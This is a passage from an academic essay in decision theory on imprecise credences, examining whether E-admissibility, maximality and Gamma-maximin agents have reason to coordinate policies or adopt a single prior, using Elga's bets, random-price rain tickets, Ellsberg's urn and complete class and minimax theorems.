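Bradley and Steele's other reply is that a rule may permit an agent to accept a sure loss but should never require it. E-admissibility and maximality meet this weaker standard, because an agent can follow either rule and take both bets. Anyone with incomparable options can face a similar loss. Suppose a person finds a career in law and a career in music incomparable, and slightly higher pay for the law job wouldn't change that. The person may give up the better-paid law job for music, and then give up music for the worse-paid law job.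 Each exchange is permissible, but the person ends up with less pay for the same work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argue that if Elga's reasoning worked, it would also show that no goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong.

This seems a good defense of the rules as standards for single choices, but it is less reassuring to an agent deciding whether to keep its rule. E-admissibility and maximality forbid refusing both bets as a plan, so by its own standards the agent has reason to avoid refusing both through separate choices that are each permitted. Pettigrew makes a similar point in defense of the objection from self-undermining, which does not depend on an outside judgment that sure losses are irrational.

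### A reason to coordinate

Chandler observes that Elga's agent never chooses between taking both bets and refusing both. At the first bet it settles only what to do about A, and by the second it can no longer change that. So the requirement to take at least one bet doesn't follow from the principle that one should never choose an option when another is better whatever happens. Chandler adds that being rational can't require the ability to bind oneself. But an agent that can choose how its future self decides has this ability, and can compare all four plans before the first offer.

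| Plan | Expected gain | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.8 | Priors that recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Take only A | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 | 0.4 or lower |
| Take only B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 | 0.6 or higher |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | none |

Gamma-maximin selects taking both. E-admissibility and maximality permit every plan except refusing both.

The agent could secure $5 by adopting 0.5 as its prior, but it could also do so by simply planning to take both bets. That plan is compatible with every prior from 0.4 to 0.6 and doesn't commit the agent to any of them. The choice among these priors would affect other bets. For example, the agent would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true if its prior were 0.58, but not if it were 0.42. Nothing in Elga's case favors one of these priors over the other. Even a prior of 0.3 meets Elga's standard,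 though an agent that adopted it would take only A, giving up the certain $5 for a gamble it values at $7.50.

Elga's objections to global rules also apply to becoming precise. If the agent changes its beliefs to 0.5, it changes its opinion of H without new evidence, as in the poncho case. If it keeps its beliefs and only calculates with 0.5, some members of its credal set will still favor refusing B when B is offered, so it needs a reason to stick with the prior, just as an agent with a plan needs a reason to stick with the plan. Physically binding itself would solve the problem either way, because it would then have no choice about B.

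Becoming precise also affects choices well beyond these two bets. Bradley describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before learning the result of either draw, an agent makes two choices in quick succession. The first is between a bet that pays 1 if the first marble is red and a bet that pays 1 if it is blue. The second is between a bet that the second marble is not red and a bet that it is not blue, at the same stakes. Many people prefer to bet on red and then on not red, since they know the chances of both. Gamma-maximin requires these choices, but no precise agent strictly prefers both, because one that thinks blue less likely than red must prefer to bet on not blue. Bradley uses this example against Sud's rule and similar proposals by Moss and Susanna Rinard, all of which tie a sequence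 of choices to a single member of the credal set.

The case for keeping these preferences is less clear if the agent can plan ahead. The two red bets have a total expected value of 1. So do the bets on blue and on not blue, because their chances add up to 1 whatever the urn contains. If the prize for blue rises slightly, the two blue bets together have a higher expected value than the two red bets under every probability function in the set that gives blue any chance. An agent that still prefers the red bets then faces much the same criticism as one that refuses both A and B.

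How much this matters depends on which bets the agent expects to face. Pettigrew describes a very risk-averse agent with precise credences. It has an even chance of being offered two bets on opposite sides of a tennis match or two bets on the same side. It declines them all, so it misses a sure gain if the bets are on opposite sides. But it prefers declining everything to any other plan it could carry out, because it puts so much weight on avoiding losses if the bets are on the same side.

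Elga's case therefore gives an imprecise agent a reason to coordinate its choices about bets A and B, which it can do with a two-line plan. The agent would have a reason to become precise only if, over a wider range of decisions, every policy its rule permits were one that an agent with a single prior would choose.

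## What E-admissibility and maximality say about adopting one prior

Elga's agent needed a plan for only two bets, and many priors fitted that plan. When the range of possible offers is wider, fewer priors fit. Suppose that tomorrow the rain agent will get a single offer of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price will be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the weather, and the agent's credences in rain still run from 0.3 to 0.7.

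Once the agent hears the price, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same choices. The agent must buy below 0.3 and refuse above 0.7. In between, it may do either, because buying has higher expected utility under some members of its credal set and refusing has higher expected utility under others.

The simplest kind of policy is to buy whenever the price t is below some threshold q. Buying at price t has an expected utility of p − t, so the policy is worth

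∫₀^q (p − t) dt = pq − q²/2

This is highest when q = p, and any other threshold lowers it by (p − q)²/2. The agent could instead toss a fair coin whenever the price is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Policy | Expected utility | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy below 0.3 | 0.3p − 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.165 |
| Buy below 0.5 | 0.5p − 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Buy below 0.7 | 0.7p − 0.245 | −0.035 | 0.105 | 0.245 |
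| Buy below 0.9 | 0.9p − 0.405 | −0.135 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Buy below 0.3, toss a coin up to 0.7 | 0.5p − 0.145 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.205 |

The coin policy is worth 0.02 less than a threshold of 0.5, whatever p is. Both policies give the agent an even chance of getting a ticket, but in the disputed range an agent with the threshold buys only at prices from 0.3 to 0.5, while one who tosses a coin is as likely to buy at 0.65 as at 0.35. For a credal set from c − d to c + d, the same calculation shows that tossing a coin over the disputed prices is worth d²/2 less than using the midpoint c as the threshold, for every p. Pettigrew used a similar example in a lecture, with a £10 bet on a tennis player at a random price, to show that, on every probability in the range, using the midpoint has a higher expected value than picking at random.

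Thresholds beat every other kind of policy in the same way. If another policy, random or not, has an overall chance q of buying, a threshold of q has the same chance but buys at the lowest prices, so it costs less by the same amount for every p. One especially bad policy is to refuse at prices from 0.3 to 0.5 and buy at prices from 0.5 to 0.7. Both rules permit each of these choices when the offer comes, but the policy as a whole is worth 0.04 less than a threshold of 0.5.

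Only threshold policies remain. Both rules forbid any threshold outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, because it is worse than some other threshold under every member of the set, as 0.9 is worse than 0.7. Both rules permit each threshold inside the range, because it is the best policy for one member. In this example, the agent may therefore choose only policies that some precise agent would choose, and its threshold identifies that agent's prior.

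As Pettigrew recounts, the statistician Mark Schervish and the philosopher Ben Levinstein earlier used random offers of this kind to compare credences under a fixed decision rule, scoring each credence by how much utility it would earn for someone who maximizes expected utility. If the price is uniformly distributed, a ticket buyer with credence q in rain earns on average (1 − q)²/2 less than one with perfect foresight if it rains, and q²/2 less if it doesn't. These shortfalls are half the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's inaccuracy. Pettigrew instead uses the offers to compare decision rules, with the credences held fixed.

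### Why E-admissibility requires a single prior for the whole policy

Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general version of this result for E-admissibility. The agent now needs a credal set that covers both the world and the problems it may face. Suppose each member of this set treats the world and the problems as independent, with probability function p for the world and m for the problems. Then E-admissibility permits a policy if and only if, for some member, the policy maximizes expected utility under p in every problem, except possibly in a set of problems with total probability zero under m.

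An E-admissible policy has to be best under some member p of the set. A policy is best under p and m only if it picks an option that is best according to p in almost every problem, for the same reason that expected utility maximization endorses itself. So an agent that applies E-admissibility to policies needs one p that supports almost all its picks, whereas an agent that applies it to each price separately can use a different p each time.

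This doesn't rule out any option at a particular price. If every p in the original credal set appears in the larger one, then each E-admissible option belongs to some permitted policy. Buying at 0.65, for instance, is part of the policy of buying at any price below 0.68. The agent can't combine it with refusing at 0.35. If the agent is certain which price it will face, it has no choices across prices to coordinate.

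The independence condition is stronger than it may look. A weaker condition, which Walley calls epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning the price leave the agent's range for rain at 0.3 to 0.7. Pettigrew and colleagues note that the problem and the world need not be independent under each member of a credal set that meets this condition. One member might make the probability of rain equal to the price wherever the price is between 0.3 and 0.7. Under that function, buying and refusing are equally good at every disputed price, so the coin policy is as good as any other and E-admissibility permits it. A permitted policy must still be best under some member, but that member's probability for rain is conditional on the problem that arrives and can therefore vary with the price.

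That seems a reasonable way to avoid coordinating if the seller sets the price and may have seen a forecast, but it is hard to defend if the agent knows the price comes from a random draw.

### Maximality and the complete class theorem

Maximality forbids a policy only if a single alternative is better under every member of the set, so it can permit policies that are not optimal under any prior. In the earlier example, the agent will be offered either a ticket on rain or a ticket against rain, each at 0.4. Suppose now that the chance of being offered the ticket on rain is only 10%. Buying whichever ticket is offered is worth 0.1(p − 0.4) + 0.9(0.6 − p), or 0.5 − 0.8p, which is −0.06 at p = 0.7. Buying only a ticket on rain has a negative value at p = 0.3, and buying only a ticket against rain has a negative value at p = 0.7. None of these policies beats refusing both tickets for every p,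 so maximality permits refusing both. E-admissibility still forbids it, since at least one ticket is worth buying at any given p.

Maximality would forbid it too if the agent could randomize. The agent could buy the ticket on rain whenever it is offered, and the ticket against rain one in nine times it is offered. It would then have a 10% chance of buying each ticket, and the policy would be worth 0.02 for every p. But the agent has to know how likely each offer is. If the chance of being offered the ticket on rain could be anything from 10% to 90%, no policy, random or not, would beat refusing both tickets under every member of the larger credal set.

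Pettigrew and colleagues therefore add two conditions for maximality. The agent must have precise probabilities over the problems, and whatever its probabilities for the world, the probability of facing a problem in which two options tie for best must be zero. The random price meets the second condition, because an agent with credence p is indifferent only at a price of exactly p. The two offers at 0.4 do not meet it, because an agent with p = 0.4 is indifferent about the ticket on rain, and that offer may well come up. Given both conditions, maximality permits only policies that almost surely maximize expected utility for a single probability function. If the agent can randomize over policies, the result holds without the condition on ties.

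The proof rests on a version of the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s for statistical procedures. One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some state. Wald called a procedure admissible if no other dominates it. Unlike E-admissibility, this doesn't involve a credal set. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it. A Bayes procedure is one that does best on average for some prior. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) that Wald showed the Bayes procedures form a complete class under strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, in which case every admissible procedure is a Bayes procedure.

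With only two states of the world, the argument is easy to draw:

1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average payoff if it rains and its average payoff if it stays dry. A threshold of 0.5 is at (0.375, −0.125), and the coin policy is at (0.355, −0.145), which is worse by 0.02 in both directions.
2. Suppose that the available points form a convex region, one without dents, as they do if the agent can mix policies freely.
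3. Take a policy that no other policy beats in both states. The points that would beat it are those above it and to its right, and none of them is available.
4. A straight line through the policy's point therefore separates the available points from those that would beat it. The line has the form w₁x + w₂y = k, and neither weight can be negative, because the line would then cut into the area above and to the right.
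5. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. They are now probabilities for rain and for dry weather, and no available policy has a higher expected utility under them.

For a threshold of q, the weights are q and 1 − q, so the construction recovers the prior for which that threshold is best.

If the agent can't mix policies, the region may have dents, and in the 10% example, refusing both tickets is in one of them. As the prior for rain rises past 0.4, the best policy jumps from buying only a ticket against rain to buying whichever ticket is offered, and no policy lies between the two. When ties have probability zero, a small change in the prior makes only a small change in the best policy's payoffs, so the policies that are best for some prior form an unbroken frontier. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) lists a similar older result, that nonrandomized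 Bayes procedures form a complete class if every prior has a unique best procedure.

The complete class theorem doesn't determine which prior the agent should use. A threshold of 0.9 meets the theorem's condition because it is the best policy at p = 0.9. Maximality rules out that threshold only because 0.9 is outside the agent's credal set.

In their theorem on maximality, Pettigrew and colleagues state that the prior behind a permitted policy belongs to the credal set, but their proof shows only that such a prior exists, not that it is in the set. For a set like the rain agent's, which is convex and includes its endpoints, the stronger claim follows from their proof together with Walley's theorem about randomizing. It can fail for a set with gaps. Suppose the credal set contained only 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would be 0.02 short of the best policy under each of them. Moving the threshold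 toward either one would make the policy worse under the other, so maximality would permit 0.5 even though it is not in the set, whereas E-admissibility would forbid it.

Pettigrew and colleagues also assume finitely many states of the world. Outside Wald's assumptions, some admissible procedures are not Bayes for any ordinary prior. Duanmu and colleagues restore the connection between being admissible and being Bayes by allowing priors that give some states an infinitesimal probability. So an agent that faces a sufficiently complicated world might have a reasonable policy that matches no ordinary prior, though this doesn't happen with the rain tickets.

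### Coordinating without becoming precise

E-admissibility and maximality permit the rain agent to adopt any prior from 0.3 to 0.7, but they never require it to become precise. An agent that keeps its credal set and writes down a threshold of 0.5 makes the same purchases as an agent with a prior of 0.5, so it does equally well under every member of the set. An imprecise agent can match a precise one in any other problem too, because the utility of a policy depends on what the agent picks, not on what it believes while picking.

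Whether the agent has a reason to change depends on what it would do otherwise. If it would toss a coin at disputed prices, any threshold between about 0.42 and 0.58 is better than tossing under every member of its set. A threshold of 0.3 is not, because at p = 0.7 it is worth 0.165, while tossing a coin is worth 0.205. So both rules permit the agent to adopt a prior of 0.3, but they don't rank doing so above continuing to toss a coin.

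The agent also can't choose its prior by lottery. Tossing a coin in advance to choose between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 is worth exactly as much as tossing a coin at each disputed price, and both rules forbid it for the same reason. Yet both rules permit either threshold the coin might select. This is awkward for an agent that has no other way to decide among the permitted thresholds.

Pettigrew and colleagues concede that the agent has to pick as if its credal set stood for one true probability that it can't identify, which is the reading of credal sets that Levi rejected. But picking this way doesn't make its credences precise. On their account, the reasons for coordinating apply to policies and not to single options, so the agent evaluates a single price just as it did before it settled on one prior.

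Pettigrew and colleagues use "modal coordination" for coordination across possible choices rather than successive ones, and they acknowledge that one might doubt its value. The rain agent will hear only one price, so it will never face the choices at other prices. If the price is 0.4 and it tosses a coin, the toss is optimal according to the member of its credal set with p = 0.4, and the agent hasn't missed a sure gain as Elga's agent did. But before the price comes, every member gives the threshold of 0.5 an expected payoff 0.02 higher than the coin's. If the agent can choose its policy at that point and cares about expected utility at all, it seems to have a reason to choose the threshold, even if it doesn't value coordination for its own sake. The doubt has more force once the agent knows the price, because it can no longer gain anything from what it would have done at other prices.

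The result is close to permissivism, the view that evidence often leaves several precise credences open and that a rational person may have any one of them. A permissivist could say that any credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable but that each rational agent has just one. Pettigrew thinks that an imprecise agent that sticks to a coordinated policy has in effect adopted a version of permissivism, while Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far apart the two positions are.

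The permissivist and imprecise accounts do seem to differ. Suppose one agent buys a bet on rain at prices below 0.3 and another at prices below 0.7. According to the permissivist, they disagree about how likely it is to rain. If they are imprecise agents with the same credal set, they have the same opinion about rain and have only chosen different cutoffs where that opinion leaves the choice open.

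A precise agent and an imprecise one may also respond differently to an offer to exchange one threshold for another. An agent with a credence of 0.5 would pay up to 0.02 to avoid having to use a threshold of 0.3. An imprecise agent may find the two thresholds incomparable, since one has the higher expected value under p = 0.3 and the other under p = 0.5, so E-admissibility permits it to accept or decline the exchange. But the agent could then pay 0.01 to switch from 0.5 to 0.3 and another 0.01 to switch back, ending up with its original threshold and 0.02 less, and the rule would permit each switch by itself. Coordination therefore helps the agent only if it sticks to the threshold it has chosen.

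### How the claim became weaker

Pettigrew at first drew a stronger conclusion, in the 2022 post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*. The post considers an agent whose credence in one of two states runs from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent will face a choice among three options with whole-number utilities, and every such problem up to some maximum utility is equally likely. Where a rule permits several options, the agent picks one at random. Every rule in the post, including E-admissibility and maximality, then ranks maximizing expected utility with a credence of 0.35 above itself. For E-admissibility and maximality, this means that the precise rule has higher expected utility on every credence in the agent's set.

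The 2023 draft extended these calculations to other credal sets and to problems with two options and any utilities from 0 to 1. In one example with three options and credences from 0.3 to 0.6, maximality ranks E-admissibility above itself. Pettigrew concluded that the usual rules for imprecise credences are impermissible "by their own lights", and that only maximizing expected utility with the midpoint of the range recommends itself. He acknowledges that defenders of imprecise credences dislike the midpoint rule because an agent that follows it is indistinguishable in practice from a precise one.

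The ticket example shows how much these results depend on how the agent picks among the options its rule permits. If its credences run from 0.3 to 0.4, tossing a coin at prices in that range has an expected payoff 0.00125 lower than using a threshold of 0.35, so an agent that must toss coins has a reason to adopt 0.35 as its credence. But neither E-admissibility nor maximality requires coin tosses. An agent can keep its credal set and its rule, pick with a threshold of 0.35, and do as well as if it had adopted 0.35.

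In the 2025 paper, Pettigrew and colleagues therefore say that these rules "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", though the rules forbid some of the policies that follow them. This conclusion is weaker than that of the earlier work, but it covers many more cases. The earlier results cover particular credal sets, mostly with all problems equally likely, whereas the 2025 theorems apply to any credal set and any probabilities over problems that meet their conditions, apart from the difficulty about gaps under maximality.

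Pettigrew and colleagues also prove that E-admissibility forbids any way of picking that gives every permitted option some chance, provided that each member of the credal set gives some probability to the agent facing a problem where the rule permits an option that is not best according to that member. Maximality forbids such picking under its stricter conditions. If the credal set has gaps, E-admissibility may forbid a coin toss even in a single known problem. Suppose the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7 and the price is 0.5. Refusing is best at 0.3 and buying is best at 0.7, so a toss is not best at either. If the set contains the full range, it includes 0.5, where a toss is as good as buying or refusing.

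The same results apply to an agent that doesn't toss a coin and doesn't know what it will pick, as long as it has precise probabilities for its own picks. People who bet on a whim, as Mahtani thinks most of us do, would then be no better off than people who toss coins.

### Imprecise picking and other ways out

A defender of imprecise credences might reply that an agent's uncertainty about its own picks should be imprecise too. Pettigrew and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a set of policies. The rain agent might say only that it will use some threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, without assigning probabilities to the thresholds in that range.

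To apply the two rules to this proposal, suppose a probability function p ranks one set of policies above another when every policy in the first set is at least as good as every policy in the second, and some policy in the second is worse than all those in the first. Then the member with p = 0.4 ranks a definite threshold of 0.4 above the unspecified one, because no threshold in the range is better at p = 0.4 and most are worse. Every other member likewise ranks its own threshold above the unspecified one, so E-admissibility forbids leaving the threshold unspecified. Maximality permits it, because the members do not all rank the same threshold above the unspecified one. For example, the member with p = 0.3 does not rank a definite threshold of 0.5 higher, since an agent who left the threshold unspecified might have used 0.3, which is better at p = 0.3.

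This difference between the rules depends on the standard of comparison. Pettigrew and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, on which every policy in one set must be strictly better than every policy in the other. By that standard, E-admissibility permits the unspecified threshold too. They favor the less strict standard because the stricter one rules out very little. That is a reason to prefer it, but a defender of E-admissibility could fairly ask for a better one, since the rule's verdict depends on which standard is used.

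It is also unclear how an agent would pick imprecisely. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest tossing a coin of unknown bias. In the ticket example, this stops the midpoint from winning under every member. If the coin might always land on "buy", using it could amount to a threshold of 0.7, which is 0.02 better than a threshold of 0.5 at p = 0.7. But the agent has a reason to avoid learning the coin's bias. If it learned the coin was fair, it would be picking randomly again, which maximality forbids here.

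One can also avoid the results of Pettigrew and colleagues by changing how one measures the value of using a rule. They point out that this is possible even if a rule's utility must be some average of the utilities of the options it permits, because the weights could vary with the state. In the ticket example, such a measure could give all the weight to buying if it rains and all the weight to refusing if it stays dry. The agent would then get credit for buying tickets on just the right days, even though the way it picks doesn't depend on the weather.

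Some defenders say instead that when a rule leaves several options open, the agent should consult an expert or gather more evidence. Pettigrew and colleagues ask why those weren't among the options to begin with. If the rain agent can pay for a forecast before it answers the seller, then buying the forecast is already one of its options, along with buying and refusing the ticket. Buying the forecast will often be a good choice. But if the ticket costs 0.5 and the forecast costs 0.4, buying the forecast has a lower expected value than refusing the ticket on every credence in the set, because even a perfect forecast has an expected gain, before its cost, of only half of p, which is at most 0.35.

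## What Gamma-maximin says about adopting one prior

An agent that applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies often has to reject the policy of following it in each problem. This happens even though the rule seems to leave the agent no choices to coordinate, since it gives every option a single score and so, apart from ties, permits only one option in each problem.

### The Ellsberg urn

Pettigrew and colleagues show this with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The agent gives red a probability of 1/3, and its credal set contains every probability x of black from 0 to 2/3. The agent will face either a choice between 1E and 1F or a choice between 2E and 2F.

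| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected utility | Lowest value over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1F | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 + 10x | 1 |
| 2E | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 − 10x | 4.33 |
| 2F | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Gamma-maximin picks the options with known chances of winning, 1E in the first problem and 2F in the second, as it did with Bradley's urn of marbles.

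Now suppose the two problems are equally likely. Picking 1E and 2F is worth 5 whatever the color, because 1E pays 10 if the ball is red, 2F pays 10 if it is black or yellow, and each pays nothing otherwise. Picking 1F and 2E is worth 6 whatever the color, because one of the two options pays 11 and the other pays 1. The two remaining policies can each have an expected value as low as 3.83. Gamma-maximin therefore selects 1F and 2E as a policy, even though it selects 1E and 2F when each problem is considered separately.

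This is strong self-undermining. Pettigrew and colleagues summarize the results for imprecise credences more mildly in their abstract, but that summary fits only E-admissibility and maximality, which always leave the agent some way of following them. In the body of the paper, they treat Gamma-maximin like the risk-averse rules.

The conflict arises because different members of the credal set are the worst case for different options. 1F does worst if the urn has no black balls, and 2E does worst if it has 60. An agent that judges the two problems separately guards against both possibilities, though they can't both be true. An agent that judges the whole policy guards against the single value of x that makes the average lowest, and no value makes the average of 1F and 2E low. In general, the minimum of an average is at least as high as the average of the minimums, and it is higher when no single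 member of the set is the worst case for everything in the average.

Foresight helped with Elga's bets because the agent could take the first bet knowing that it would then want the second as a hedge. It doesn't help the urn agent in this way, because that agent gets only one problem and has no other bet for 1F to offset when it chooses between 1E and 1F.

The result also depends on how likely the agent thinks each problem is. If the agent can't randomize, Gamma-maximin rejects its own policy when the chance of the first problem is between 35% and 65%, and selects it outside that range. If the agent can randomize, Gamma-maximin rejects its own policy unless that chance is 0% or 100%. At 10%, for example, the agent could always pick 1F in the first problem and pick 2E one time in nine in the second. That guarantees 6.53, while picking 1E and 2F guarantees 6.33.

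Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a more general result. Under the same conditions as their theorem on maximality, Gamma-maximin permits only policies that almost surely maximize expected utility for a single prior. So when the choices it selects in separate decisions do not form such a policy, it rules out the policy of making them.

### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann first proved in 1928, identifies the prior that the selected policy fits. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best policy for a precise agent with prior p. The least favorable prior is the member of the credal set for which V(p) is lowest. According to the theorem, this lowest value equals the highest expected utility that any policy can guarantee:

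max over π of (min over p of Eₚ(π)) = min over p of V(p)

No policy is worth more than V(p) under p, so no policy can guarantee more than the lowest V(p). It is harder to show that some policy does guarantee that much. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, give a version for an agent that wants to keep its losses low. They assume finitely many states, bounded losses, a convex credal set that includes its boundary, and an agent that can randomize. The best guarantee might still be a limit that no policy reaches, but some policy does reach it if the agent is randomizing over finitely many options.

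Let π* be a policy with the best guarantee, and p* the least favorable prior. By the theorem, π* is worth at least V(p*) under every member of the set, including p*. No policy is worth more than V(p*) under p*, so π* is optimal for a precise agent with that prior. And p* is a worst case for π*, because π* is worth at least as much under every other member. Game theorists call such a pair a saddle point, meaning that if an opponent chose the prior to hurt the agent, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

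The agent sometimes has to randomize to guarantee the lowest V(p). In the three-way choice between the free tickets and the sure 0.4, the lowest V(p) was 0.5, and the rain agent could guarantee that much only by tossing a coin. Randomizing is unnecessary if the payoffs of the agent's policies already form a convex set, or if the policies do as well without randomizing as with it. Thresholds for random prices are an example of the latter, since for any random policy, some threshold is at least as good.

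The least favorable prior need not be unique. In the urn example, every prior that gives black a probability between 7/30 and 13/30 is least favorable, and choosing 1F and 2E maximizes expected utility under all of them.

A least favorable prior does not always determine the right policy, so the agent sometimes needs to adopt the policy as well. Grünwald and Dawid consider someone who must guess whether an event will happen, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and knows nothing about the event's probability. The least favorable prior is 1/2, and under that prior every way of guessing is equally good. But only tossing a fair coin keeps the expected loss at 1/2 whatever the true probability is. An agent that made itself precise with a prior of 1/2 would be free to guess "yes" every time, and would then be certain to lose if the event's probability were 0.

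### A prior that follows the offers

Random prices remove this difficulty, because each prior then has essentially one best policy. Suppose the agent will get a single offer tomorrow. With chance w it is a ticket on rain, and otherwise it is a ticket against rain. The price is random and uniform between 0 and 1, and neither the price nor the kind of ticket depends on the weather. The agent's credences in rain still run from 0.3 to 0.7.

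A policy now needs two thresholds. If the agent buys a ticket on rain below q and a ticket against rain below r, its expected utility is

w(pq − q²/2) + (1 − w)((1 − p)r − r²/2)

A precise agent with credence p uses q = p and r = 1 − p, so its expected utility is V(p) = wp²/2 + (1 − w)(1 − p)²/2. This is lowest at p = 1 − w, which is therefore the least favorable prior if it lies within the agent's range of 0.3 to 0.7. Otherwise, the least favorable prior is the nearer end of that range.

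If both kinds of ticket are equally likely, the least favorable prior is 0.5, and the agent should plan to buy any ticket that costs less than 0.5. This plan is worth 0.125 whatever the chance of rain, because a change in that chance raises the value of one kind of ticket as much as it lowers the value of the other. Grünwald and Dawid use the term "equalizer rule" for a policy whose expected loss is the same under every prior in the set. An agent that instead applies Gamma-maximin to each offer separately pays at most 0.3 for either kind of ticket. That policy is worth 0.105, also whatever the chance of rain. The agent's caution therefore loses it 0.02, the same amount it lost by tossing a coin at disputed prices in the earlier example.

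The difference grows as the credal set widens. An agent whose credences in rain run from 0 to 1 would refuse every ticket if it decided case by case, and would gain nothing. The plan to buy below 0.5 would still be worth 0.125.

| Chance that the ticket is on rain | Least favorable prior for rain | Guaranteed by the best plan | Guaranteed case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
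| 20% | 0.7 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

In the first and last rows, the agent's separate choices already match those of a precise agent, so it has no reason to change. In every other row, the agent should abandon its own policy under Gamma-maximin.

The evidence about rain is the same in every row. It restricts the prior for rain to between 0.3 and 0.7, and within that range the prior depends only on which tickets the agent expects to see. The prior falls as tickets on rain become more common, because the agent then has more to lose from dry weather. If the seller printed more tickets on rain, someone who inferred the agent's opinion from its purchases would conclude that it had become more doubtful about rain, even though its evidence had not changed.

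The prior also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Grünwald and Dawid treat the lowest achievable expected loss as a generalized entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the kind of loss. The least favorable prior is the member of the credal set with the highest entropy in this sense. If the agent must announce probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true outcome, the measure is Shannon entropy. If it must estimate a number and its loss is the squared error, the measure is the variance. Suppose a number is 0, 1 or 2 and the agent knows nothing else about it. The least favorable prior for the first task gives each value a probability of 1/3, while the one for the second gives 0 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each and rules out 1.

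*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) defends worst-case rules against the charge of pessimism by pointing to their connection with maximum entropy, since people do not usually think of maximum-entropy priors as pessimistic. This is a fair defense of many of the policies these rules select, but a weaker one of the priors as beliefs. An agent would be making a mistake if it believed the number couldn't be 1 just because it was about to be scored on squared error.

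Suppose an agent expects an even mix of tickets and becomes precise by adopting 0.5 as its prior, but then only tickets on rain arrive. It buys tickets priced below 0.5, which guarantees it only 0.025. If it had kept its credal set, it could have made a new plan to buy only below 0.3, which would guarantee it 0.045.

If the agent had foreseen this, the lower guarantee might be part of a good plan. Suppose it had given a 10% chance to a day with only tickets on rain and otherwise expected an even mix. Then w would be 0.55, and the least favorable prior would be 0.45. The agent would accept a poor guarantee on the unusual day to get a better one overall. The objection to a fixed prior applies to changes that the agent didn't foresee or whose probability it couldn't estimate.

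The argument for a single prior weakens once the agent's probabilities for the offers are also imprecise. If w could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the best plan is to buy either kind of ticket for less than 0.46. No prior for rain gives both thresholds, since a precise agent's thresholds add up to 1. But this plan is only slightly better than adopting a prior of 0.5, because it guarantees 0.1058 instead of 0.105. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the best plan is to buy either ticket for less than 0.3, which is the same policy the agent would follow by applying Gamma-maximin case by case. Adopting a prior of 0.5 would then reduce the guarantee from 0.045 to 0.025.

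### Choosing like a precise agent

An agent that follows the best plan for an even mix of tickets buys exactly what a precise agent with a prior of 0.5 would buy. Kuzmics (2017) discusses this kind of match in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities.) Kuzmics calls someone who makes decisions by Wald's statistical methods a "Waldian". A Waldian may have preferences that no expected utility maximizer could have, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even when using Wald's worst-case rule.

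In the ticket example, the imprecise agent and a precise agent with a prior of 0.5 make the same choice but have different preferences. With an even mix of offers, both agents' favorite policy is to buy below 0.5, so they choose the same policy whenever that one is available. Suppose instead that they could only choose between the policy that suits a prior of 0.7 and the policy of buying either ticket below 0.3. The precise agent values both at 0.105, so it would pay nothing to have one instead of the other. Under Gamma-maximin, the first is worth 0.065, its value at p = 0.3, and the second is worth 0.105, so the imprecise agent would pay up to 0.04 to have the second instead of the first.

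*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics 2022) finds the same kind of match in financial markets. Economists have used worst-case rules to explain why many people hold no shares. Suppose an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a trader may buy or sell up to one unit. If the trader's credence in the higher value runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the asset's expected value runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A trader who follows Gamma-maximin will stay out of the market at any known price between those two figures.

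But traders can also place limit orders, which fix how much to buy or sell at each price before the price is known. As with the ticket thresholds, a trader who chooses not to trade at some prices earns less on average than one who buys one unit below a suitable cutoff and sells one unit above it, whatever the asset turns out to be worth. If prices are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a trader who abstains from −0.4 to 0.4 earns 0.42 on average, while one who uses a cutoff of 0 earns 0.5.

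Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds much more widely, including for many risk-averse traders and for prices that carry information about the asset. For any limit order that a trader with a standard aversion to unknown probabilities would place, some expected utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk would place the same order. If the trader's uncertainty is a closed, convex set of probability functions, the maximizer's prior can come from that set. They conclude that, where limit orders are available, this aversion can't explain anything about trading that expected utility couldn't.

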